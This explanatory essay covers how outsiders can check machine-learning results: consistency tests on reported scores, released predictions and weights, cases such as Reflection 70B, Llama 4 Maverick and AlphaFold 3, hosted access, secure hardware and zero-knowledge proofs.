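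Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present *mlscorecheck*, free software for these tests. The user enters the scores, their precision and a description of the experiment. In one of their examples, the test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the reported sensitivity is 0.81, so the model must have classified 81 positives correctly. The reported accuracy of 0.8464 corresponds to 931 correct answers in total, so 850 of them must be negatives. These counts also match the third reported score, so the software finds no inconsistency. If the paper had reported an accuracy of 0.8474, the total would have to lie strictly between 932.0 and 932.3, which is impossible for a whole number.

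Fazekas and Kovács used the method to test the scores in 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and found that most of the papers ranked methods by scores that were not comparable. The most popular dataset, DRIVE, has 20 test images, each with a round picture inside a black frame. The frame takes up about 30% of the pixels and is easy to classify correctly because it contains no vessels. Some authors count these pixels and others don't, often without saying so. A model with an accuracy of 0.95 inside the circle gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 0.965 if the frame is included. Fazekas and Kovács tested each score under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. The others fitted exactly one, which showed whether the frame had been counted, so Fazekas and Kovács could convert the scores to a common basis and publish a new ranking.

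In another case, the test pointed to a specific error. Several papers reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. One reported a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447. Accuracy is the average of the other two weighted by class size, so it should have been about (38 × 0.9139 + 262 × 0.9733)/300 = 0.966. This relation is not exact here because the scores were averages over five parts of the data. Fazekas and Kovács therefore checked all 918 ways of distributing the recordings over the five parts, and none could produce the three scores. The paper mentioned adding synthetic positives, which brought the number of positives to 244. With 244 in place of 38, the weighted average is 0.945, and the scores become possible. The authors had probably tested the model on synthetic recordings that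 closely resembled its training data, a form of leakage. Another team had already reached this conclusion about 11 papers, but only by reimplementing each method.

An impossible score does not always mean that the experiment was bad. Fazekas and Kovács also looked at the ten most cited papers in a survey of skin lesion classification. Seven gave enough detail for a test, and five of these had some inconsistent scores. Three of the five had only a few, which may be typing errors. Another used unusual definitions of sensitivity and specificity, which explained the mismatch. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier audit of their own that found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers. That audit built on an older consistency test, DConfusion, which according to Fazekas and Kovács can raise false alarms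 because it ignores rounding and averaging. The 22 may therefore include some papers without errors.

Passing the test is weak evidence, especially when the test set is large. With 10,000 images, every accuracy with three decimals is possible. Authors can make this checking unnecessary by publishing the number of correct and incorrect answers for each class in each run, which is only four whole numbers per run when there are two classes.

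### Shared results in two fields

Researchers in time series classification have long shared their results. They test new methods on the UCR archive, a public collection of datasets. *Bake off redux* uses 112 of these, and the experimenters published all their results files on the web. A newcomer can download the files, run one new method on the same splits of the data and compare it with dozens of others. However, researchers who develop methods on the same datasets for years may fit their methods too closely to those datasets, so the experimenters collected 30 new datasets.

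Research on tabular data, which comes in rows and columns like a spreadsheet, has been less consistent in releasing raw results. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 earlier benchmark studies, of which four had shared no reusable results, seven had shared only scores, and two had shared both scores and predictions. Erickson and colleagues also judged most of the datasets in these studies unsuitable, for reasons such as duplication, leaked answers and unclear origin. In one study with 196 datasets, only 13 met their criteria. That study released its scores, so a reader can recalculate its conclusions from those 13 datasets, which is not possible for the four studies without reusable results.

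Erickson and colleagues built a benchmark, TabArena, from 51 datasets and trained about 25 million models for it, which took around 15 years of computing time. They released the scores, running times, settings and predictions, so others can add a model without repeating any of that work. They disclose that one of them helped create RealMLP, the model at the top of the main ranking. People with no stake in RealMLP can use the released results to check its position.

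The files also show how much the ranking depends on how results are combined across datasets. TabArena's main ranking uses Elo, a chess rating system based on wins and losses between pairs. By Elo, RealMLP comes first and TabPFNv2, a model pretrained on other tables, comes eleventh out of 44 entries. TabPFNv2 comes first by the harmonic mean of its ranks, which rewards a model for being excellent on some datasets even if it is poor on others. It also wins on 11 datasets, more than any other entry. Its Elo rating is low partly because it can handle only 33 of the 51 datasets, and Erickson and colleagues filled in the scores of a simple baseline for the rest. For a user whose data resembles those 33 datasets, the results on them alone are more relevant, and TabPFNv2 does very well there.

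Adding a competitor only makes sense if both models used the same data, and a dataset's name does not guarantee this. Erickson and colleagues found that benchmarks had often used the same name for data with different columns, or even a different quantity to predict. They partly blame OpenML, the public repository that hosts TabArena's datasets. A higher version number there may only mean that somebody uploaded another file under the same name. But OpenML gives each dataset and task its own number, and a task specifies the column to predict and the split into training and test data. A results file should therefore identify its data by these numbers.

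### The model's output on each test example

Releasing every output preserves information that nobody can recover from a score. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their scores are the same whether they fail on the same 100 questions or on two entirely different sets of 100, but in the second case at least one model answers each question correctly. TabArena's stored predictions let Erickson and colleagues calculate how a combination of all their models would perform, and it beat every individual model. They could also work out how the ranking would have changed if they had chosen settings with one validation set instead of eight.

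Stored outputs also help when the benchmark contains errors. If every good model gets a question "wrong", the answer key may be mistaken. Oh cites Gema and colleagues, who found systematic errors in MMLU and showed that correcting them changes the ranking of models. Anyone who has the old models' answers can mark them against a corrected key, even if the models are no longer available. In knowledge graph completion, readers could have seen from a file of every candidate's score that thousands were tied.

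Released outputs can reveal the test answers, which developers could then use in training, deliberately or by accident. This hardly matters for the UCR archive and OpenML, where the answers are already public, but it is a serious problem for secret test sets. If a model is right 97% of the time, its outputs are an answer key with 3% errors. Organisers can instead publish only each item's number and whether the model got it right. This is enough to compare two models item by item and to find items that every model gets wrong, although only the organisers can then look at those items. Even these marks can reveal answers if the questions and the model are both public. Anyone could run the model and look up whether its answer was right, which on a yes-or-no question always reveals the correct answer.

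The other objection is that raw results can expose private information. A medical model's output may reveal a diagnosis, and a language model may repeat names from a patient's file. Removing names is not always enough, because an unusual combination of age, hospital and illness can identify a person. For such data, authors can publish counts of correct and incorrect answers by class, which still let readers recalculate most common metrics. The hospital can keep the full file and let an outside reviewer examine it under a confidentiality agreement. Neither objection justifies withholding scores by dataset and seed, since these normally reveal nothing about individual items or people.

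### Consistent results from a faulty experiment

A results file can be complete and consistent and still come from a bad experiment. Suppose the paper on premature birth had included every prediction and listed all 244 positives. Readers could have recomputed every score from the file, and the scores would have passed the consistency test, but the training data would still have contained near-copies of the test data. Similarly, readers could have recomputed the published score of KBAT, a knowledge graph model, from a file of its outputs, even though its code leaked test facts into training.

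A reader also cannot be sure that the outputs came from the model the paper describes. The file may be from another configuration, attached by mistake. A program that generates fake scores, like the one behind the AI-written paper on image models, could just as easily generate a fake prediction for every test example, and the totals would match the reported scores.

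## What pretrained weights allow others to check

With pretrained weights, others can run the model themselves and check its score, instead of relying on a file of predictions that may have come from somewhere else. To check whether the paper's procedure reliably produces such a model, they would have to retrain it. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 84% for a new training method, and others also get 84% when they rescore the released checkpoint. They then know that the model exists and is as accurate as reported, but they would get the same 84% if nine other runs of the method had ended at 80%. Those other runs matter to someone who wants to train another model with the method, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to use the released one.

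### Rescoring step by step

Rescoring starts with checking that the weights file is the right one. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight changes the string. If the paper includes this string, anyone can calculate the string for the downloaded file and compare the two. Otherwise, the file's name may be the only link to the paper, and authors can upload a new file under the old name.

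The tester then builds the network from the released code and loads the weights into it. If some weights are missing, some loading programs only print a warning and use random numbers in their place. The model still runs but performs badly, and a tester who overlooks the warning may blame the authors.

The test data needs the same preprocessing as in the original experiment. An image model trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 will probably fail on values between 0 and 255. For a language model, the text has to be split into tokens and long texts trimmed in the same way.

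Before making predictions, the tester switches the network from training mode to evaluation mode. Many networks use dropout, which turns off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. If dropout stays on during testing, the scores will be too low and will change from run to run. Saving the output for every test example is also worthwhile.

It also helps to score the outputs twice, once with the authors' script and once with an independent one. If the scores differ, the cause must be in the scoring, as it was with the tied candidates in knowledge graph completion.

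Finally, the tester compares the new score with the published one. A gap of 0.001, as with the knowledge graph model ConvE, is negligible. If the gap is larger and the authors released their outputs, the tester can look for a pattern in the examples that differ. If they are all long texts, for example, the trimming is the likely cause. If the authors released only a score, the tester has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Epoch AI, a research group, compares developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the results of its own runs. Its standard error is about 2 to 3 percentage points and it tests at the 5% level, so it would not flag a gap smaller than about 4 to 6 points, even though many papers claim improvements smaller than that.

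Rescoring takes little computation because it skips the training. To make a prediction, a language model processes each token once, which takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about four more operations per weight, so training takes about three times as much computation per token. Biderman and colleagues trained each of their Pythia language models on about 300 billion tokens, while a benchmark of 10,000 questions with 500 tokens each has 5 million. Training therefore takes about 3 × 300 billion / 5 million = 180,000 times as much computation as rescoring, whatever the size of the model. The ratio is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, but it is still about 9,000 with 10,000 tokens per question.

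Many papers are too expensive to rerun in full. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that an organisation called SAI estimated the cost of rerunning all the experiments in each of 105 papers from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, at ordinary cloud prices. The median was about $8,900, but 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million.

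### Counting parameters

Released code is often enough to count a model's parameters, but a checkpoint can also show how many of them the authors trained. Many researchers save memory by training only a small part of a large pretrained model to adapt it to a new task, and they advertise how small that part is. A reader who has both the original model and the adapted checkpoint can count the values that training added or changed.

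One of the papers in SAI's audit reported training 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but its released checkpoint had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. For a base model with 7 billion parameters, that would be 442 million instead of 54 million. The accuracy in the paper may still be right, but the method needs more memory than the 0.77% figure implies, and comparing it with methods that do train under 1% would be unfair. The mismatch doesn't show what went wrong. The authors may have left some layers out of their count or uploaded a checkpoint from another experiment. In the second case, a model with 0.77% may well exist, but nobody else can test it.

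Authors can prevent such doubts by taking their parameter counts from the saved files. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a paper on estimating how far to trust answers from models that process both images and text, lists the number of trainable parameters in the checkpoint for every method, base model and seed. Three methods have a fixed design, so their counts should be the same for all five seeds, and readers can confirm that they are. Two others repeat their design search for each seed, so their counts can vary, and a single advertised figure might not match the checkpoint a reader downloads.

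### Attacking the model and testing it on new data

Weights are especially useful for checking claims of robustness. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph with tiny pixel changes that cause the model to mistake a cat for a truck. Many papers propose defences and report the model's accuracy under attack. This accuracy depends on the quality of the attack as well as the model, and researchers who have spent months on a defence may not attack it very hard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers soon found the evaluations of most proposed defences to be wrong or incomplete.

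Carlini and colleagues urge authors to release both their code and their pretrained models. An eight-page conference paper often has no room for every detail of a defence, and some researchers can't afford to train the model themselves. Rebuilding a defence also takes time. One group that tested defences from the 2018 ICLR conference spent five times as long reimplementing them as attacking them.

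Carlini and colleagues add that the released model should be the one evaluated in the paper, because a comparison with the paper may not be exact with any other model. This matters most when outsiders and the authors disagree. If outsiders defeat a copy they trained themselves, the authors can reply that it was worse than the original, but they can't say this about the model they released.

The strongest attacks need the model's weights because they follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Some defences only make the gradient useless to an attacker and leave the model as easy to fool as before, which is called gradient masking. A tester can look for this by also running attacks that don't use the gradient. These attacks have less information and should succeed less often, so if they succeed more often, the defence is probably masking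 the gradient. The tester can also allow larger and larger changes to the image. The model should eventually do no better than guessing, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

Outsiders can combine new attacks with the authors' own. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and the authors' attack fools it on 40 of them, which leaves an accuracy of 60%. An outsider's attack also fools it on 40. Trying both attacks gains nothing if these are the same 40 images, but if they are 40 different ones, the model is fooled on 80 and its accuracy drops to 20%. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since somebody may find a better attack later.

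Researchers can also test released weights on data collected after training. If the authors publish a hash of the weights file in March and a hospital takes new scans in June, those scans can't have leaked into the training. A lower score on the new scans doesn't prove that the old test data leaked, because the new scans may be harder. But if other released models score 2 points lower on the new scans and this one scores 15 points lower, leakage is a plausible explanation, although this model may also depend more on features of the old scans.

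### When the released model did not get the published score

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open-source model in the world. It was supposedly a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that had learned to check its own answers. Shumer released the weights, and Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, tested them on the MMLU exam questions. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that the weights scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B.

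According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer blamed the upload, saying the public file mixed the weights of several models. Artificial Analysis then got access to a version on a private server, which did better, though not as well as announced, but it couldn't tell which model the server was running. Shumer's company uploaded new weights, and these did significantly worse than the private version.

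In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, gave a different explanation. As VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes, Chaudhary had found a bug in the evaluation code. It mishandled responses from an outside service and so inflated some scores, including those on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. Chaudhary released the weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code, along with new scores:

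| Benchmark | Announced in September (%) | Revised in October (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval | 90.13 | 87.63 |

The drop on HumanEval is about three of its 164 programming problems, which could easily be chance, but the drop on GSM8K is more than 50 of 1,319 problems. The bug could account for that drop and for the nine-point drop on MATH. It could not explain why the public weights did so badly on MMLU, where the revised score is higher than the original. That result still needs another explanation, such as the faulty upload.

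Some users suspected that the private server had passed their questions on to Anthropic's model Claude. Chaudhary denied this, but one Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that would fit the denial. The files released in October can't rule this out. If Shumer had published the hash of the original weights in September, anyone could have checked whether the October file was the same.

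Meta disclosed that one of its scores for Llama 4 Maverick came from a different version than the one whose weights it released in April 2025. Its launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), gave a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That rating belonged to "an experimental chat version". Meta said in its fine print that it had optimised this version "for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental version's answers were longer, had more formatting and used many emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

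A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in its entry's name. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its policies. Meta's defence is partly right, since it did not hide the difference and people may have preferred the experimental version's answers. But a developer who chose Maverick for its rating would have downloaded a different version from the one that received that rating.

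### The chip placement dispute

In both of these cases, outsiders could test the weights regardless of how the developer had trained them. A long dispute over chip design, however, is about the training procedure. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described how Google trains a neural network to arrange the large components of a chip, such as blocks of memory. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google pretrains the network on other chip designs, then trains it further on the new one. It published code in 2022 but not the pretrained weights, and the main tests used secret designs from Google's own processors.

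Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the code on designs available to them and trained the network from scratch each time. A commercial tool usually gave better layouts than the network, and so did simulated annealing, a much older method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had not run the published method. They argued that leaving out the pretraining took away the network's ability to learn from experience. They also complained that the test used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many of the programs that collect experience for the network, and stopped training too early.

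Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch partly because they had neither the pretrained weights nor the designs Google had used for pretraining. Another reason was that Google had reported in its code repository that, on a public design called Ariane, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the pretrained ones in the paper.

The test is weak evidence against what the 2021 paper described, a pretrained network with a large computing budget. It is better evidence about what others could achieve with the files Google had released at the time, although the objection about computing power applies here too. Google could have avoided much of the argument by releasing the pretrained weights with the code.

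In September 2024 Google released a checkpoint pretrained on 20 blocks from its processors. Others can now start from it and measure how much the pretraining helps. But Google still recommends that users pretrain on their own designs, so if the checkpoint did badly on somebody's chip, Google could answer that the chip was too different from the 20 blocks. Without those blocks, nobody outside the company can repeat the pretraining.

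### What weights cannot show

Pretrained weights don't reliably show how a model was trained. A model trained on the test questions will get the same high score when others rescore it. The Nvidia researcher Jim Fan, whom The Decoder cites in connection with Reflection 70B, considers it easy to inflate benchmark scores by training on reworded test questions. A search for exact copies would miss these. If a language model completes a test question word for word, this can reveal that the question was in its training data, but a model that doesn't do this may still have been trained on the question.

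A checkpoint doesn't show whether the authors trained one model or picked the best of 20. If they picked the best, rescoring confirms that model's score, but readers who train one model the same way should expect a lower score. Releasing the checkpoints for every seed would help readers see how reliable the training procedure is, if the authors include the failed runs.

### Adding the training data, its order and intermediate checkpoints

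Developers can close some of these gaps by releasing the training data too. Chaudhary reported finding no significant overlap between Reflection 70B's training data and the benchmarks, and others could check the data themselves. VentureBeat reports that one person who did so found many instances of the phrase "as an AI language model", which suggests that another chatbot had written much of the data and that nobody had cleaned it properly. Readers still need some assurance that the released data is what the model was trained on.

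Pythia was an early attempt to release the whole course of training. Its 16 models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained half of them on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other half on a copy with near-duplicates removed. They published 154 checkpoints for each model, including one from before training started, and a program that reconstructs exactly which text the model received at each update.

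The Pile has about 334 billion tokens, but the models trained on the original version stopped after 300 billion, so they weren't trained on about a tenth of it. Finding a test question in the Pile therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on that question. With the reconstructed data order, others can look up whether the model was trained on it and at which update, and then compare the model's answers just before and just after.

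Intermediate checkpoints also let others repeat part of a model's training. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with mostly feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, and found less gender bias on a benchmark chosen for this purpose. A sceptic could instead leave the data unchanged and train from one checkpoint to the next. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, out of 143,000 in total, so this would take only about 0.7% of the computation of a full run. If the result is close to the published checkpoint, the sceptic has good evidence that the developers used the published code and data, at least for that stretch. To continue exactly from a checkpoint, the sceptic would also need the saved state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, because it keeps running averages from earlier updates.

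Biderman and colleagues trained one model for each model size and version of the data, so their release does not show how much a model trained with another seed would have differed. Others therefore cannot use the released weights alone to test how reliable the training procedure is.

The Allen Institute for AI has since applied this approach to far more capable models. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Like other current language models, Olmo 3 was trained in several stages. It started with a broad mix of text, moved on to a smaller selection with more mathematics and code, and then learned to handle long documents. Further stages taught it to follow instructions and to reason before answering. The institute published the data, code and checkpoints for these stages. If the model's mathematics score jumps during one stage, others can find that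 stage by testing the checkpoints, which they couldn't do with only the final weights. They can then search the stage's data for the test questions, or remove the suspicious documents and repeat the stage from the checkpoint before it.

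## Checking results when the model cannot be released

The Allen Institute released far more of Olmo 3 than most developers release of their models. Many developers keep their weights or data private, some for good reasons. But a reason for withholding one file may not apply to the others, and outsiders can check some results without the model.

### What each reason justifies

Patient privacy is a strong reason to withhold medical data, and it can also be a reason to withhold weights, because attackers can sometimes extract information about the training data from them. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise during training, which limits the influence of any one patient but usually makes the model less accurate. Training code contains no patient data, so privacy is no reason to withhold it. Raw results are usually safe to release if they list only a random ID, the model's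 score and the correct diagnosis for each scan.

The risk of misuse comes mainly from releasing the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help someone make a toxin, it can't recall them, and users can train away the model's safeguards. The same risk may justify withholding the training code and data, since others could use them to build a similar model. It rarely justifies withholding the scoring code, or a list of which test questions the model got right. The model's full answers are a harder case, because a correct answer to a question about toxins may itself be dangerous.

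Commercial value is a reason to withhold weights and often training code, which may have taken a company years to develop. It is a weak reason to withhold scoring code or test-set predictions. Competitors can train models to imitate published outputs, but a few thousand predictions wouldn't help them much.

Authors withhold code much more often than these reasons explain. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found that only 65 (17.5%) shared any code, even counting those that offered it on request. The share was 15.8% up to 2023 and 19% among the remaining 200 studies. Many of these studies presumably used private scans, but that doesn't explain why they didn't share their code.

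### Google's breast cancer screening model

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations it had not been trained on. They did not release the code because, they said, it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They considered the written description detailed enough for others to rebuild the system.

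Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, showed that nobody could have retrained a breast cancer screening system from its published description without guessing some of the settings. The system combined three networks, which assessed single lesions, whole breasts and whole cases. For the lesion and case networks, the description lacked the learning rate, the number of epochs and the settings for augmentation. Augmentation makes random changes to the training images and can considerably affect a model's performance.

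Haibe-Kains and colleagues also suggested that Google could publish the code, even if nobody else could run it, and demonstrate the processing on a small public dataset. If Google could not share the scans, they said, it could share the model's predictions and the correct labels so that others could redo the statistics. Failing that, it could let a few independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis.

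McKinney and colleagues replied that researchers could apply for access to the largest dataset, a British collection called OPTIMAM, but that the American scans were not theirs to share. They published the missing settings in an addendum but declined to release the code, because most of the system was built on programs that Google had already made public, and much of the rest only moved data and coordinated Google's computers. They also kept the model private. They argued that regulators usually treat such software as a medical device, so releasing it without approval could lead to misuse, and that it was unclear who would be liable for harm. They added that the weights might expose patient data and that medical technology had to remain commercially sustainable.

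These are good reasons for withholding a model that a clinic could install and use, but much weaker reasons for withholding the code. McKinney and colleagues considered the code for data input and output to be of "scant scientific value", but the error that dropped the last batch in time series forecasting was in this kind of code. When asked for the predictions, they gave only a general caution about anything derived from patient data. With the predictions and labels, readers could at least have recomputed the comparison with radiologists.

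Google has since tested a newer version of the system with British hospitals and universities, in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used mammograms from 115,973 women, after replacing any women whose images Google had already used to train or test the system. The model detected 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It gave false alarms for 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the first reader.

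This study is a large replication of the claim that the system can match radiologists, but several of its authors work for Google. Outsiders can apply for the images, which takes 2 to 12 weeks, but they can't rescore the model without its weights. The study also can't confirm the 2020 scores, because those came from an older version of the model.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, such as DNA or drugs. *Nature* published Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on May 8, 2024. The code for AlphaFold 2 had been open, but with this paper readers got only pseudocode (an outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run) and access to a web server for non-commercial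 use.

Ten scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The scientists complained that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and none for new drug-like molecules, although such predictions were among the paper's central claims. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and even then nobody could be sure that it matched the original.

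The ban on most molecules that bind to proteins made it impossible to repeat the full test on PoseBusters, one of the benchmarks in the paper. Even without the ban, the daily limit meant that one user would have needed 43 days to test all 428 of the benchmark's proteins with bound molecules.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish AlphaFold 3 without its code. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), Skipper said that the journal allows exceptions to its code-sharing policy, considers factors including biosecurity, and arranges alternatives such as pseudocode in such cases. DeepMind had said that the AlphaFold 3 server balanced access for researchers against the company's commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a repost of a *Nature*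 news story. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, which would explain why the server excluded drug-like molecules.

After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised on the social network X to release the model for academic use within six months. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* welcomed the promise but warned that a post on X was not binding. Isomorphic Labs announced the release on November 11, 2024, just within the six months. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them.

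The protest therefore achieved a lot. The release also weakens the case for having withheld the code in May, since six months would hardly have made dangerous code safe. It included code for running AlphaFold 3 but not for training it, so academics could rescore the model but not retrain it. Outside researchers have built an open counterpart, OpenFold3, but it did not appear until October 2025, about seventeen months after the paper. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies are jointly training it on their own data without revealing their secrets, so commercial secrecy does not rule out working on an open model.

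### Hosted access and why it expires

With hosted access, such as the AlphaFold server, the developer keeps the model and the checker sends inputs and receives outputs. The checker learns how well the service performs on those inputs on that day. But the checker has to trust that the developer is running the model described in the paper, which was the problem with the private server for Reflection 70B. The developer also sees the test questions and could use them to train its next model.

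Hosted access usually ends within a few years, because a model costs money to run even if few people use it. A language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. When most customers have moved to a newer model, the provider can earn more by using those GPUs for the new one. 虎嗅网 reports that four of the ICML 2026 oral papers that SAI audited depended on models that were no longer online. Other researchers can't reproduce those results, although the providers might be able to if they kept the weights.

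A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Mossel (2026) warns in *The Refutability Gap* that such updates may leave even the original team unable to reproduce an experiment. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, which helps until they retire those versions. Authors who use a hosted model should therefore save its outputs so that others can recompute the scores after the model is no longer available.

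### Reviewers and independent testers

Authors can instead show their code and weights to reviewers in confidence. Reviewers with full access can read the code, rescore the model and attack it, so they can check as much as the public could with the same files. Readers, however, learn only that the reviewers were satisfied. They have to trust that the reviewers ran something, and reviewers rarely have much time. The arrangement also depends on the journal insisting on it, as Dunbrack's experience shows.

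An independent tester can publish a score that readers can use directly. In CASP, a regular contest in protein structure prediction, the organisers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so good predictions cannot come from memorising them. Contestants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the real structures. During the 2024 contest, CASP16, AlphaFold 3 was still available only through its server, but outsiders could use the server to make predictions for the contest's proteins. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson analysed the results and published the scripts and details of the predictions.

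With medical images, it is often easier to bring the model to the data. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes software that installs several breast cancer models, runs them on a dataset the user chooses and calculates the relevant metrics. A hospital can use it without sharing its scans.

Such local tests matter because a good average score may not carry over to a particular hospital. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system alongside normal screening at two London services, without letting it affect any patient's care. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further examination, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the system's threshold on images from around 2016, and by 2023 the services had newer machines and different patients. Raising the threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%.

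Readers still have to trust the tester to keep the test data secret, test the right model and publish bad results as well as good ones. The tester also has to limit the number of attempts, because a developer that can submit 100 versions and publish the best score is using the hidden test set as a validation set. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the tester has to send the test questions there, so they are no longer secret after the first test.

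### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. This lets a developer and a tester work together without showing each other the weights or the test data:

1. The tester writes the evaluation program. The developer reads it to make sure that it won't leak the weights, and both calculate its hash.
2. The machine loads the program into the protected area, where the processor encrypts everything in memory.
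3. The processor calculates the hash of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer certifies. This signed statement is called an attestation. The developer and the tester check the signature and the hash.
4. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the test data, both encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.
5. The program runs the model and releases the score, together with the hashes of the weights and the test data. It signs this report with a key that the attestation covers.

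A reader who checks the signatures can confirm that the specified program produced the reported score from weights and test data with the specified hashes. If the developer published the hash of its weights in the paper, the reader can also confirm that the tester scored the model from the paper.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run benchmarks on Llama 3.1. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that this protection slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7% on GPUs that support it. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and it almost disappeared for large models and long texts.

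Readers have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the evaluation program, which could contain a scoring bug. They also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack demonstrated in October 2025, extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer with such a key could sign a report of a test that never took place. It is therefore safer to run the evaluation in a data centre that neither the developer nor the tester controls.

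### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in hardware with mathematics. It convinces others that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, which here are the weights:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later swap them for others that match it.
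2. The tester publishes the test data. This has to come second, since the developer could otherwise train on the data before committing.
3. The developer runs the model and expresses every step as equations between whole numbers, which means rounding the weights.
4. The developer's software generates a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy all these equations and lead to the stated score.
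5. Anyone can check the proof with a small program, without the weights.

Checking a long calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, is an example. Suppose someone claims that the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices A and B is C. Calculating the product in the usual way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random vector r and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes only 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million. If r comes from a large enough range of numbers, a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Proof systems for neural networks use related random checks, and carry them out on commitments so that the matrices stay secret.

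Generating the proof is the slow part. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per question, a benchmark of 10,000 questions would take 104 days. Without proofs, a modern GPU can process a 500-token question in less than a second. Researchers have since developed faster systems, but proving a run still takes far more computation than the run itself.

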